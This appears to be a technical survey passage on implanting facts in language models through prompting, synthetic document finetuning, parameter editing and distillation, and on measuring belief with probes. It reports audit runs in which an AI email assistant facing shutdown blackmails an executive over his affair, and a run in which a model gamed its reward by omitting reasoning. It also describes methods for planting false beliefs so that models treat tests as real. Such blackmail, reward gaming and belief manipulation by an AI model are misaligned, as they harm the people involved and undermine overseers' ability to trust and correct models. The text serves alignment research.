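
How the weights are changed matters as much as whether the fact goes in the weights or the prompt. If the likely questions are known in advance, finetuning on the facts and their consequences can match or beat a prompt, as it did on several tests with invented words. Parameter editors usually receive only the bare fact, so their poor portability is weak evidence that richer training, such as synthetic document finetuning or training a model to reproduce a prefix's effect, would have the same problem.

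For a few recent facts, the prompt remains the better choice on current evidence, because it supports more inferences than a parameter edit.

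## Does the model believe the fact or only go along with it?

A model that reads "Messi plays for Inter Miami" in its prompt may answer that he lives in the United States either because it treats the sentence as true or because it is only going along with it. If a user then asks "Are you sure?" or an old article in the conversation places Messi in Paris, a model that was only going along may return to its stored answer. Most of the accuracy scores in the preceding sections come from questions without such a challenge, so they are a poor guide to which is happening.

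The difference matters to researchers who want a model to hold a false belief. The blog post *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* gives the example of testing whether a model would try to escape from its developer's computers. If the model is only playing along with the idea that it could escape, its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity.

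Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, propose a measure called belief depth, which is how far an implanted fact behaves like one that the model learned in ordinary training. It has three parts:

- **Generality:** does the model use the fact in tasks and reasoning that concern it only indirectly?
- **Robustness:** does the model keep to the fact when it examines its own answer or when someone argues against it?
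- **Internal representation:** does the model's internal activity on the implanted fact resemble its activity on true statements?

"Belief" is shorthand here for these patterns of behaviour and internal activity. It implies nothing about whether a model experiences anything.

### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues chose 24 facts in four grades of plausibility. The knowledge cutoff is the date at which a model's training text ends.

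| Grade | Facts | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers bake cakes at 450 °F. (The usual temperature is 350 °F.) | Basic knowledge |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and uses it to seal its own cracks. | Specialist knowledge |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down an offer from the LIV Golf league in June 2022. | Reports of one event |
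| After the cutoff | 5 | The US government dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days. | Nothing in the training text |

The last grade is easier than it looks. The researchers started from surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and in the false versions these events didn't happen. An unedited model already finds that more likely, so a high score there says little about the method. (The published list also includes an attack on Minnesota lawmakers in June 2025 that really took place, so it may not always give the false version.)

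Each fact came with a world description of several paragraphs, which the paper calls a universe context. The context for cakes also recommends frozen butter, vinegar and a quarter cup of vanilla. This detail makes a claim more believable and can settle questions the claim leaves open, such as whether the year would still be the same length if gravity followed an inverse cube law.

### Three ways to implant a fact

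For the prompting method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts for each fact, all meant to be as convincing as possible. The researchers then showed the model the false world description next to a true one, asked which was more likely, and kept the system prompt that most often led it to choose the false one. The results therefore show prompting near its best, at least for Llama 3.3 70B, the open Meta model used in most experiments.

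AlphaEdit, the parameter editing method, can't take a whole description as input, so Slocum and colleagues split each one into single claims and rewrote every claim as a change of object, such as "The optimal temperature for cake baking is 350F → 450F". Short claims lost their connection to one another ("The amendment passed by 52%–48%" doesn't identify the amendment), but longer ones blurred the internal vector that AlphaEdit changes. More rewrites of each claim didn't help, and the method did poorly throughout.

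The third method was synthetic document finetuning (SDF), which teaches a fact through a large body of invented text:

1. A language model lists kinds of documents that might mention the fact, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then specific ideas for each kind.
2. It writes the documents, all of which treat the fact as true, and then criticizes and revises them.
3. The researchers finetune the target model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. As in ordinary pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token.

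Each synthetic document begins with a short marker that the model doesn't learn to predict. Without the marker and the web pages, the finetuned models tended to bring up the implanted fact where it didn't belong. One model that had learned false trial results for a drug against the nerve disease ALS mentioned the drug in advice about writing a novel.

SDF costs far more than a prefix. The documents for one fact come to about 20 million tokens, which cost roughly $80 to generate with a small Claude model. Models typically began to answer in line with the fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Training on paraphrases of the world description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect ones.

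SDF has uses besides implanting falsehoods. It is one of three steps that Anthropic, which develops Claude, uses to align its models. The documents in this step reflect the principles Anthropic wants the models to follow.

### Does the fact carry over to indirect tasks?

The table shows how the tests of generality and robustness work for the cake example.

| Test | Task |
|---|---|
| Downstream task | Write code for a smart oven, or a web page with a cake recipe. |
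| Causal implication | Suggest temperature-related safety rules for a commercial bakery. |
| Fermi estimate | Estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. |
| Instruction to doubt | Answer a question about baking under a system prompt that casts doubt on recent training. |
| Critique | Find what is false in a text that recommends 450 °F. |
| Debate | Discuss the baking temperature over four turns with a model that argues against 450 °F. |

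A Fermi estimate is a rough calculation from a chain of guessed quantities. Maintenance costs depend on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run, so the false temperature could affect the estimate even though the question doesn't mention it.

In the first three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each response better fitted the false world or the real one. Prompting did about as well as SDF except on egregious facts, where neither method scored high on downstream tasks. The effects of both methods also carried over to questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean.

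One false fact was that traders unconsciously favour prices that match ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a trading algorithm, the prompted model proposed building this effect into it and cited the invented research from the world description. In another test, models estimated the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The prompted model mentioned the effect but answered $23 million, almost the same as the $23.4 million from the AlphaEdit model, which didn't use the fact at all. The SDF model answered $66 million, after assuming much larger programmes and adding income from research partnerships. One set of rough estimates is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a model can mention a fact without the fact changing its answer.

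The scoring may also overstate how well all the methods do on Fermi estimates. Slocum and colleagues dropped ambiguous responses, but their instructions to the judge defined ambiguity differently for each test. A response about causal implications that left out the false fact generally counted as fitting the real world, while a Fermi estimate that left out the details separating the two worlds counted as ambiguous and was dropped. A model that used the false fact in three of ten answers and avoided the subject in the other seven would therefore score 30% on causal implications but 100% on Fermi estimates.

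SDF doesn't always generalize this well. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models finetuned on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. Their sentiment changed on directly related questions, but not on loosely related ones or in downstream tasks. These subjects involve opinions as well as facts, which may explain some of the difference.

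### What happens under challenge

The instruction to doubt was a system prompt telling the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should "answer according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". With this prompt, the prompted models used the implanted facts much less often, while the SDF models changed only slightly.

In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights, but the false world description says that it passed by 52% to 48%. In the paper's transcripts, the prompted model dropped this version as soon as it was given the instruction to doubt, and correctly answered that the amendment had failed. The SDF model repeated that it had passed and added details from the false description.

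In the critique test, the researchers showed each model a false account of the vote, said that another language model with some false beliefs had written it, and asked what was wrong. The prompted model identified the false result and gave the real one, in which 59% of voters were against. The SDF model objected to a minor point about a six-week abortion ban and again answered that the amendment had passed.

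In the debate, the opposing model, Claude Sonnet 4, mostly argued that such a narrow victory couldn't have had such immediate legal effects. This is a poor argument, since a narrow majority is enough to pass an amendment. The prompted model defended its account at first, then apologized, and by the end called it "problematic", but it never gave the real result. The SDF model conceded that the vote had divided the state but kept to the false result throughout.

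Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) worked less well on egregiously false facts. A model trained on an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to critique a text. Longer reasoning had little effect on whether a model kept to the implanted facts. Slocum and colleagues used SDF to implant six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and let it use up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice to bake cakes at 350 °F, but it still chose the implanted 450 °F. It switched between the false and the true version in at most about 10% of its reasoning.

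### Is giving way a fault?

A model that drops a falsehood from its prompt when challenged may be doing what a user would want. If it defended every prompted claim against all objections, anyone able to add text to its prompt could make it spread misinformation. Du, Kümpel and colleagues, in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, start from the view that a model should sometimes accept what a user believes and sometimes keep to what it already knows. By that standard, the prompted model's answers in the first two Kansas tests were good. Its answers in the debate are harder to justify, because it gave in to weak arguments without returning to the true fact.

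The comparison may also be unfair because the instruction to doubt was worded for finetuned models, and prompted models haven't been finetuned on the false facts. The AlphaEdit model replied that it wasn't "bound by any finetuning". Slocum and colleagues also tried a version that only asked the model to scrutinize its knowledge before answering. This version still substantially reduced the prompted models' use of the false facts and hardly affected the SDF models, so the mention of finetuning can't explain the whole difference.

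When a false fact is stated in the prompt, the true one is still in the weights, so a model told to rely on its own knowledge can tell which to use. After SDF, both versions are in the weights, and the same instruction no longer distinguishes them. The test therefore partly measures where a fact is stored. This fits Jeripity Venkata's finding, described earlier, that several 2026 models almost always repeated a false sentence from the prompt but rarely did so when told to use their own knowledge.

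This weakness is a serious defect for a researcher who needs a model to hold a false belief throughout a long test. It may also affect true updates, but the evidence for that is less direct because these tests were designed for false facts. A model trained before Messi's move has no stored knowledge of it, so it might abandon the correct new club as easily as a false one. A fact about a new person or event should be safer, because the model has no older answer to return to.

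### What truth probes detect

A truth probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether the model represents a statement as true. It computes

p(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here h is the vector of internal activity at the last token of the statement, and the probe learns the vector w and the number b from examples. The further h lies in the direction of w, the closer p(true) gets to 1.

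For their standard probes, Slocum and colleagues used 200 true and false statements about everyday categories, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company or a plant. They applied the probes to multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts. If the model believes the implanted fact about cakes, the probe reverses the correct labels, classifying the answer "450 °F" as true and "350 °F" as false.

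By this measure, both prompting and SDF succeeded on most facts, except the most egregious ones. A prefix can therefore change how a model represents a claim internally as well as what it writes. But adding the instruction to doubt weakened the effect more for prompted facts than for those implanted by SDF.

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) suggests why probes can classify prompted facts as true. The study replayed prewritten conversations to Gemma, an open model from Google. In one, the assistant describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The model's internal representation of what is factual could change dramatically over such a conversation, while its representation of generic facts stayed roughly the same. A standard probe may therefore detect what counts as true within the current conversation,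 which could mean what is true for a role the model is playing.

Adversarial probes are a stricter test. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, and included another 20 facts without implanting them. They trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones on 59 of these 60 subjects, then tested it on the remaining one. This time, the training examples included implanted falsehoods labeled "false". Training could therefore use any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from the truth, as long as that direction also worked on the held-out subject.

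These probes identified prompted falsehoods as false. They also identified most of the falsehoods implanted by SDF, but missed all the events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. For the falsehoods the probes missed, the researchers found no linear difference between them and ordinary knowledge.

A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a fact, because the probe may rely on another difference. Slocum and colleagues examined one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Some of the features that counted towards "false" responded to false claims and conspiracy theories, and one responded to hypothetical scenarios. Some that counted towards "true" responded to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents use words of surprise much more often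 than ordinary web text does, so the probe may partly have detected their style. The model they analysed was trained with SDF, so the analysis doesn't show which differences the probes found in prompted models.

The researchers included the 20 implanted true facts to limit this problem, because a probe that detected only whether a fact was implanted would wrongly classify them as false. When the researchers left these facts out of the probe's training data, the probe correctly classified more of the false events from before the cutoff, which suggests that SDF leaves traces unrelated to truth.

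SDF may also affect how a model represents truth in general. *What happens when you train models on false facts* found that probes separated true from false statements less well after SDF on false facts, including the one about cakes. Some of SDF models' apparent belief could therefore come from a weaker distinction between true and false. Other evidence on prompted facts points towards disbelief. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found that a model without special training nearly always named the prompt as its source and internally represented the false fact as false.

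### Better prompts and open pretence

Slocum and colleagues also compared ways of prompting, and ranked the best of the 20 written system prompts first, many-shot prompting second, and pasting the world description into the system prompt last. Many-shot prompting added 20 sample exchanges to the world description. Eight gave answers in line with the false fact, and 12 gave true answers about unrelated subjects to keep the model generally truthful. The order of the first two is uncertain, because a chart caption in the paper describes many-shot prompting as an improvement on the usual setup. The last place is clearer, because the pasted description did worse on every measure. The way a prompt presents detail therefore matters as well as the amount.

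In another variant, the prompt told the model to pretend that the false description was true. The model then scored well on open questions and on multiple-choice questions that offered both versions, but poorly when it was also told to scrutinize its reasoning. *How Can You Tell if You've Instilled a False Belief in Your LLM?* reports a more extreme result for the false claim that honey spoils quickly. With a two-sentence instruction to pretend, Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on all four measures from earlier work on SDF: two kinds of multiple-choice question, open questions, and a choice between the true and false versions with reasoning. When the system prompt simply stated the claim as fact, the model did badly on all but the easiest measure.

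The model was following an explicit instruction to pretend, so such scores can't establish belief by themselves. The post considers the objection that someone could fool a pregnancy test by adding hormones to the sample, but that doesn't make it a bad test in normal use. Similarly, a question asked without any request to pretend may still reveal what a model believes. But models sometimes treat an implausible statement in a prompt as an implicit request for role-play, so a prefix that never uses the word "pretend" can have the same effect, especially if the fact is absurd.

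The two studies had different results on whether an instruction to doubt reveals that the model is only pretending to believe the fact. In the honey test, the score stayed near 100% when the prompt also said that the model had just been finetuned on something false. The tests used different false facts and prompt lengths, and perhaps different instructions to doubt, so small changes in wording may determine which instruction a model follows.

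Another approach is to give the model a reason to stop pretending. Slocum and colleagues described situations in which an answer based on the false fact would cause real harm. For subtle facts and events from before the cutoff, the model instructed to pretend then used the false fact much less often than the SDF model did. This suggests that the instructed model's earlier answers were partly an act.

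But refusing to cause harm isn't a reliable sign of disbelief. The blog post tested the claim that bleach is an effective sports drink, using questions from people who planned to drink it. No method scored high, including finetuning on 10,000 synthetic documents, which also did poorly on ordinary questions about the claim. A commenter suggested that some documents might have contradicted it. The post also describes the opposite case, in which DeepSeek R1 gave harmful answers even while noting in its reasoning that the situation was fictional.

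*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses a related distinction by the philosopher David Chalmers between a model that merely plays a role and one that has realized it. An experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests that the distinction also matters during training. They finetuned a model on conversations in which a system prompt gave the false description and told the model to pretend. When they removed that prompt for the test, the model no longer used the false facts. But when they trained on ordinary synthetic documents with a warning that the contents were false, the model still adopted all but the egregious facts. Their explanation is that the instruction to pretend let the model learn a role without changing what it says outside that role.

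### Where the text appears

The source of a statement in the prompt also affects how much weight the model gives it. Slocum and colleagues presented the same kind of world description in several ways. It had the least influence as a system prompt, and more when a user cited it with growing confidence and authority. It had the most influence when it appeared as a web search result, as if the model had found it on its own.

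A search result with the true account substantially reduced the SDF models' use of the false facts, even though those models had withstood argument. A search result with the false account had a similarly strong effect on the unedited model, despite its stored knowledge. So detailed evidence in the context can override even a deeply implanted fact, and the standard comparison, which puts the fact in a system prompt, probably underestimates what text in the context can do. These experiments measured how far the evidence changed an answer, not whether a fact from a search result would withstand the doubts and debates that led models to abandon facts stated in system prompts.

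## Can training deepen the effect or make it outlast the prefix?

Training might fix two weaknesses of a prefix. The first is that the model often treats the fact as a claim from the prompt rather than as something it learned in training. To fix this, researchers keep the prefix and train the model once to treat whatever fact it contains as true. The second is that the effect ends when someone removes the prefix. To make the effect last, researchers train the model on particular facts until it answers without the prefix as it did with it.

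### Training a model to accept any fact in a tag

Ordinary SDF implants a fact more deeply than a prompt does, but every new fact needs another training run. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single run that would cover any fact. Their method, prompt-conditioned SDF, works as follows:

1. A language model writes about 10,000 false facts in 31 fields, from earth science to films. They range from absurd claims to plausible events after the model's knowledge cutoff.
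2. Other models write up to 500 documents per fact, such as news articles and textbook passages, that all treat it as true.
3. Each training example starts with a system prompt that states one fact inside a tag, followed by one document about that fact.
4. The target model learns to predict the document. The tag and the fact don't count towards the loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce.

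In one example, the tag states that a space probe found Jupiter's Great Red Spot gone in December 2026, and the document is an article saying goodbye to the spot. A model predicts the article better if it relies on the tag. Since other examples have different facts, learning to rely on the tag helps more than memorizing this particular fact.

The training data also includes examples meant to limit side effects. Some documents follow a tag that states a true fact, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. Ordinary requests come with no tag, an empty tag or an unrelated tag, and the model learns to answer them as it did before training. These requests serve the same purpose as IKE's retain demonstrations. When the researchers trained on documents alone, the effect also appeared in prompts without a tag.

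### Counting only answers that don't cite the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger measure success by the belief rate:

belief rate = (answers that act on the fact and don't cite the prompt) / (all answers)

Another language model judges each answer, including any written reasoning. An answer that cites "the provided facts" counts as a failure, even if it follows them. In one test, the original Qwen3-8B followed the false fact in 30% of its answers, but only 8% of its answers did so without citing the prompt.

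The researchers then tested facts that had not appeared in training. On simple questions, the belief rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. An appendix gives about 0.54 for 100 facts when citations are excluded, so the higher figures may include some answers that cite the tag. Most of the gain came from the first 100 facts, and each tenfold increase after that added about 0.1. At that pace the rate would reach its maximum of 1 at a little over 200,000 facts, so the trend must flatten by then.

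More documents per fact helped less. In a smaller experiment with 40 facts, the belief rate was 0.21 with one document per fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500.

The same language model wrote the training facts and the test facts, which may have made the test easier. On 50 false claims from two public datasets, including RippleEdits, the rate was lower than on the model-written test facts, but it also rose with more training facts, from about 0.16 with 100 to about 0.6 with 4,000.

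Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model, did worse on this measure. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, it followed about 90% of the test facts, but at most 20% of its answers did so without citing the prompt. All these models are small by current standards, and Sutradhar and Roger expect that more capable ones may more easily detect when a tagged fact conflicts with their stored knowledge.

### How it compares with one training run per fact

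For the main comparison, the researchers trained one model on 1,025 facts with the new method. They also trained 25 models with ordinary SDF, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

| Test | Example | Prompt-conditioned SDF against ordinary SDF |
|---|---|---|
| Causal implication | How old is Apple? (Tag: Bill Gates founded it in 1995.) | Nearly equal, except for events after the cutoff |
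| Fermi estimate | How high is Canada's capital? (Tag: it is New York, in the Himalayas.) | Nearly equal, except for events after the cutoff |
| Downstream task | Plan a trip to Canada's capital. (Same tag.) | Cites the prompt far more often |
| Question that assumes the truth | Which ferries offer the best view of New York's skyline? (Same tag.) | Lower for every kind of fact |
| Push-back | "Are you sure?", then a claim that reliable sources disagree | Lower |

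When the method works, the model presents the fact as its own knowledge. In the Apple example, it reasoned "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995 by Bill Gates" and calculated that the company was 28 years old. When another model had to explain why Apple's own history places its founding in Cupertino in 1976, it invented a rebranding campaign.

Some of the successes are doubtful, though. One question was how many years separated the founding of Facebook and the creation of Python "based on this account". The model's reasoning referred to "the given account", yet the judge counted the answer as belief without citation. Because the question's wording encouraged the model to suppose the fact, the answer is weak evidence about belief either way.

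In a separate test with 80 facts, a model trained with prompt-conditioned SDF still asserted the false fact after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model with plain prompting. The rebuttals claimed that authoritative sources disagreed but gave no evidence.

The weak results for events after the cutoff matter most to anyone who wants to use a prefix for news. Ordinary SDF handles such events easily because no stored fact contradicts them. With the new method, the model more often attributes them to the prompt, probably because it has no other source for them. This lowers the belief rate, but users may well prefer an answer that names its source.

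### Why rewarding silence weakens the measure

To reduce citations of the tag or the system prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An answer scored 1 if it acted on the false fact without mentioning either source anywhere, including in the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. They kept ordinary requests in the training mix and rewarded the model for answering them as the original model would.

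The extra training raised the belief rate on several tests. Under push-back, the model kept to the fact in 55% of conversations, up from 47%. The gain was larger when the tag held a news article or policy document instead of one sentence. With such documents, Qwen3-8B's belief rate rose from about 0.4 to at least 0.69. However, the model did slightly worse than before on questions that assumed the truth.

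The reward is almost the same as the belief rate, so a model can earn it by no longer mentioning the tag, without changing how it treats the fact. In one failed run, the model reached a belief rate of 1.0 by writing almost no reasoning. Testing on other kinds of question reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since a habit of not mentioning the tag could carry over to those questions too. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge this, and it is one reason they also examined the model's internal activity.

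### What the Jacobian lens detects

The Jacobian lens estimates which words a model's internal activity would favour if it continued to the output. For a token's representation h at layer l, it computes

word scores = U · norm(J h)

Here J is a matrix that approximates how a change at layer l affects the final layer, norm is the model's usual rescaling step, and U turns the result into a score for every word. Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring words meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. They did this at the closing tag, before the model had written anything, and averaged the counts over the middle layers.

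| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it learned | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | Another false fact | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

So the original model represents a prompted falsehood as false, while prompt-conditioned SDF removes nearly all of that signal. In the models trained with ordinary SDF, the lens still separated the fact each had learned from other falsehoods, as expected.

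A low reading doesn't by itself show belief. Training also reduced the signal for false statements in a system prompt without the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34, so it may have weakened the model's response to falsehoods in general. Before reinforcement learning, the readings also didn't predict which facts the model would defend under push-back (a correlation of 0.03). Afterwards, the model tended to give up facts with higher readings more easily (−0.37).

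In 2025, Slocum and colleagues found nearly the opposite for ordinary prompting, with standard truth probes classifying most prompted falsehoods as true. Several differences could explain this. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, a model almost nine times as large, with a long description chosen for its persuasiveness, whereas the lens was applied to a short fact in an unfamiliar tag. Also, a probe detects whether activity on a claim resembles activity on true statements, while the lens detects whether words such as "false" are close to being expressed. A model playing a role might show both patterns.

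Results from the stricter adversarial probes of 2025 agree with those from the lens, since the probes classified prompted falsehoods as false. Separating the effect of the tool from the effects of the model and the wording would require applying the lens and both kinds of probe to the same model and prompts.

### First trials in alignment audits

Sutradhar and Roger developed the method for alignment audits, which test whether a model behaves badly when it has the chance. A model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested, so an auditor might want it to believe the situation is real. With a working tag, the auditor could try many such beliefs without training a new model for each.

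The first trials showed no clear benefit. They used a scenario in which an AI email assistant learns that an executive will shut it down and that he is having an affair. Without any added statement, the trained Qwen3.6-27B used the affair to pressure him in 13 of 120 runs. With a statement that the deployment was real, it did so in 8 runs when the statement was in the tag, 13 when it was in the ordinary system prompt and 20 when it was in the user's message. The model had rarely mentioned that the scenario might be a test, so there was little suspicion for the statement to remove.

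Goals worked no better in the tag than in the system prompt. An instruction to put results above ethics raised blackmail from 11 to 23 of 60 runs when it was in the system prompt, but only to 14 when it was in the tag.

The trained model also behaves quite differently from the original before any fact is added, which is another problem for an auditor who uses it to learn about the original. The untrained model resorted to blackmail in 121 of 240 runs, and the trained one in only 33.

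In another respect, prompt-conditioned SDF did less damage than ordinary SDF. When asked whether invented things such as the "Ondari River" were real, the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.01. This rose to 0.34 after ordinary SDF and 0.12 after prompt-conditioned SDF.

### Training the prefix into the weights

Prompt-conditioned SDF still needs the fact in every prompt. To remove this need, researchers use context distillation, which trains an unprompted copy of the model to imitate the prompted original. In the opening section's notation, the goal is to make the copy's output, f′(q), close to f(p + q).

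The usual loss compares the two models' predictions at every token of an answer y:

loss = Σ D_KL( P_teacher(· | p, q, y so far) ‖ P_student(· | q, y so far) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure used in the persuasion score described earlier. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Here is a made-up example with two possible answers to "Which club does Messi play for?"

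| | P(Inter Miami) | P(Paris Saint-Germain) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with the prefix | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Student before training | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.15 |
| Student partway through | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Student at the end | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |

The first loss is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. Ordinary finetuning would keep pushing the probability of Inter Miami towards 1, while distillation stops once the student matches the teacher. If the question is about the capital of Poland, the prefix hardly changes the teacher's answer, so the loss starts near zero and training changes the weights very little.

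The loss also limits the student, because a student that matches its teacher perfectly copies the teacher's mistakes, including any inference that the prompted model failed to make. Training has to add something else for the student to do better than the prompted model.

### Early results with definitions

*Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* applied this idea to new entities in 2023. Given a one-sentence definition of ChatGPT, for instance, a language model generated five short continuations. The teacher received each continuation after the definition, and the student received it without the definition. The loss covered only the words after the entity's name, because the student's input doesn't identify the entity before then.

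Most of the learning came from words that the definition made easier to predict. For example, if a definition mentions Bangladesh, the teacher assigns "Dhaka" a higher probability in a later sentence, and the student learns to do the same.

The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia sentences about entities from 2022, where lower is better.

| Model | No definition | Finetuned on the definition | Distilled, own continuations | Distilled, GPT-3.5 continuations | Definition in the prompt |
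|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | 31.0 | 28.5 | 26.0 | 25.3 | 21.9 |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.6 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.2 |

Distillation with GPT-3.5's continuations recovered 63% of the prompt's benefit on GPT-Neo and 57% on Llama-2. Finetuning on the definition recovered 27% on GPT-Neo and made Llama-2 slightly worse.

The content of the continuations matters less than one might expect. When the researchers used continuations about other entities and put the right name in front, GPT-Neo's perplexity still fell to 26.7. Most of the information must therefore have come from the definition given to the teacher.

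On the easier Entity Inferences questions, GPT-Neo scored 61.8% after distillation with its own continuations and 60.0% with the definition in its prompt, a difference of three questions out of 170. It scored 65.9% after distillation with GPT-3.5's continuations, perhaps because GPT-3.5 added information of its own.

False facts were harder to distil. On 150 CounterFact edits, the distilled GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 79% of the time, compared with 100% for ROME. It preserved facts about neighbouring subjects somewhat better than ROME did, but far worse than the unedited model.

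### A teacher that changes during training

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Editing*, developed a version in which the teacher learns too. Despite the title, their method, ICE, changes the weights, so it isn't in-context editing in the sense used here. Its loss has two parts:

loss = finetuning loss + λ × D_KL( P(· | p, q) ‖ P(· | q) )

The first part trains the model to give the right answer, for example that Donald Trump rather than Joe Biden is the US president. The second moves the model's answer probabilities without the prefix closer to its probabilities with the prefix. The current model produces both sets of probabilities, but each training step holds the prompted set fixed. The prompted model, which acts as the teacher, can therefore improve during training when the original model doesn't follow its prompt well.

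On a set of recent Wikidata changes, Llama-2-7B trained with ICE always gave the new fact and scored 61.0% on portability. ROME scored 36.6%, but a simple form of finetuning reached 59.3%, so distillation accounts for little of ICE's lead over ROME. ICE had a clearer advantage in text quality, as its output drifted much less from what the original model would write.

An ablation raises doubts about how much the prefix contributed. When Qi and colleagues kept the teacher fixed, portability on zsRE was 53.3% with the new fact in the teacher's prompt and 53.8% without it. The prefix helped only when the teacher changed during training, raising portability from 46.0% to 55.5%.

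### Why the student must not see the fact

In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) tested what kind of training text works best. They wrote 75 invented but plausible news items, with five questions about the consequences of each. One item defines "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) · y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28.

Finetuning Qwen2.5 models on the news alone worked poorly, in line with the experiments on invented facts described earlier. The best alternative was to have the model write questions about a news item, answer them with the item in its prompt, and train on the questions and answers without the item. In mathematics and coding, this brought the larger models close to their accuracy with the news in the prompt. The gap was wider for discoveries, records and political events.

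When the news item stayed in the conversation before each training question, the model learned almost nothing from the same data. Park and colleagues call this contextual shadowing. The model can already predict the answer from the news item, so there is little error to correct. In distillation, the loss is zero if the student also receives the prefix, because its predictions match the teacher's from the start.

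The same effect may help prompt-conditioned SDF, where the fact comes before every document. The model then has little need to memorize the fact and can learn to rely on the tag instead. Whether to leave the fact in the training text therefore depends on whether the training is meant to deepen the prefix's effect or to make it outlast the prefix.

Training a fact into the weights can also make the model worse at using that fact when the prompt states it. In most of Park and colleagues' runs, as the model got better at answering without the fact in the prompt, it temporarily got worse at answering with it there. Longer training often reversed the decline.

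### Background stories and multi-step questions

A model can still fail to use a distilled fact when a question needs it as one step among several. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) therefore train on such questions directly in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*. Suppose the new fact is that Robert Sterling runs McDonald's. A language model writes a short story about his appointment. The target model then writes questions that use the fact as an intermediate step, such as "What is the slogan of Robert Sterling's company?" The teacher answers with the story in its prompt, and the student learns to match those answers, usually without seeing the story.

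The table gives portability (%) for Qwen3-32B when it reasons before answering. The realistic updates are changes such as new company heads, and the invented ones come from MQuAKE. None of the methods had the new fact in the prompt at test time.

| Training | Realistic updates | Invented edits |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 3.6 | 14.2 |
| ICE | 50.5 | 22.0 |
| Finetuning on direct questions | 83.5 | 27.1 |
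| Distillation on direct questions, with reasoning | 44.4 | 60.8 |
| Distillation on multi-step questions, answers only | 94.4 | 43.6 |
| Distillation on multi-step questions, with reasoning | 89.8 | 83.0 |

Training on answers alone worked best for realistic updates but did badly on invented edits. The model scored 89.0% on invented edits when it had to answer immediately, so it had learned the facts but didn't stick to them when it reasoned first. In one case, it recalled that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, called this "fictional" and returned to what it had learned before. Training on the teacher's reasoning as well mostly prevented this.

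The story mattered because it changed how the teacher reasoned. When the teacher received only a bare fact, it sometimes wrote that it had to use the user's claim even though it conflicted with the real world. A student trained on such reasoning learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption. Because distillation can pass on how the teacher treats a fact, a more convincing prefix helps even when the student never sees it.

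### Answers that contradict themselves

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, studied a related failure, in which an edited model gives the new fact and then retracts it. For example, the model might output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then a sentence later that it is really in Paris.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues made Qwen2.5-7B begin its answer with the new fact, without editing its weights. The model contradicted this opening 95.6% of the time. When the prompt also explained the change, for instance that a diplomatic agreement had moved the tower to Rome, the rate fell to 6.6%. This is strong evidence that giving a reason for a change makes a model more likely to accept it. The experiment doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that changing isolated facts is flawed in principle, because it didn't test weight edits, and it is reasonable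 for a model to correct a false sentence forced into its answer.

Their method, CODE, trains this effect into the weights in two stages. The student first learns from selected answers that the teacher wrote with the explanation in its prompt. The student then writes its own answers without the explanation, and the teacher supplies the target probabilities for each next token. This second stage is called on-policy distillation because the student trains on its own output. Doing so teaches it to recover from its own mistakes.

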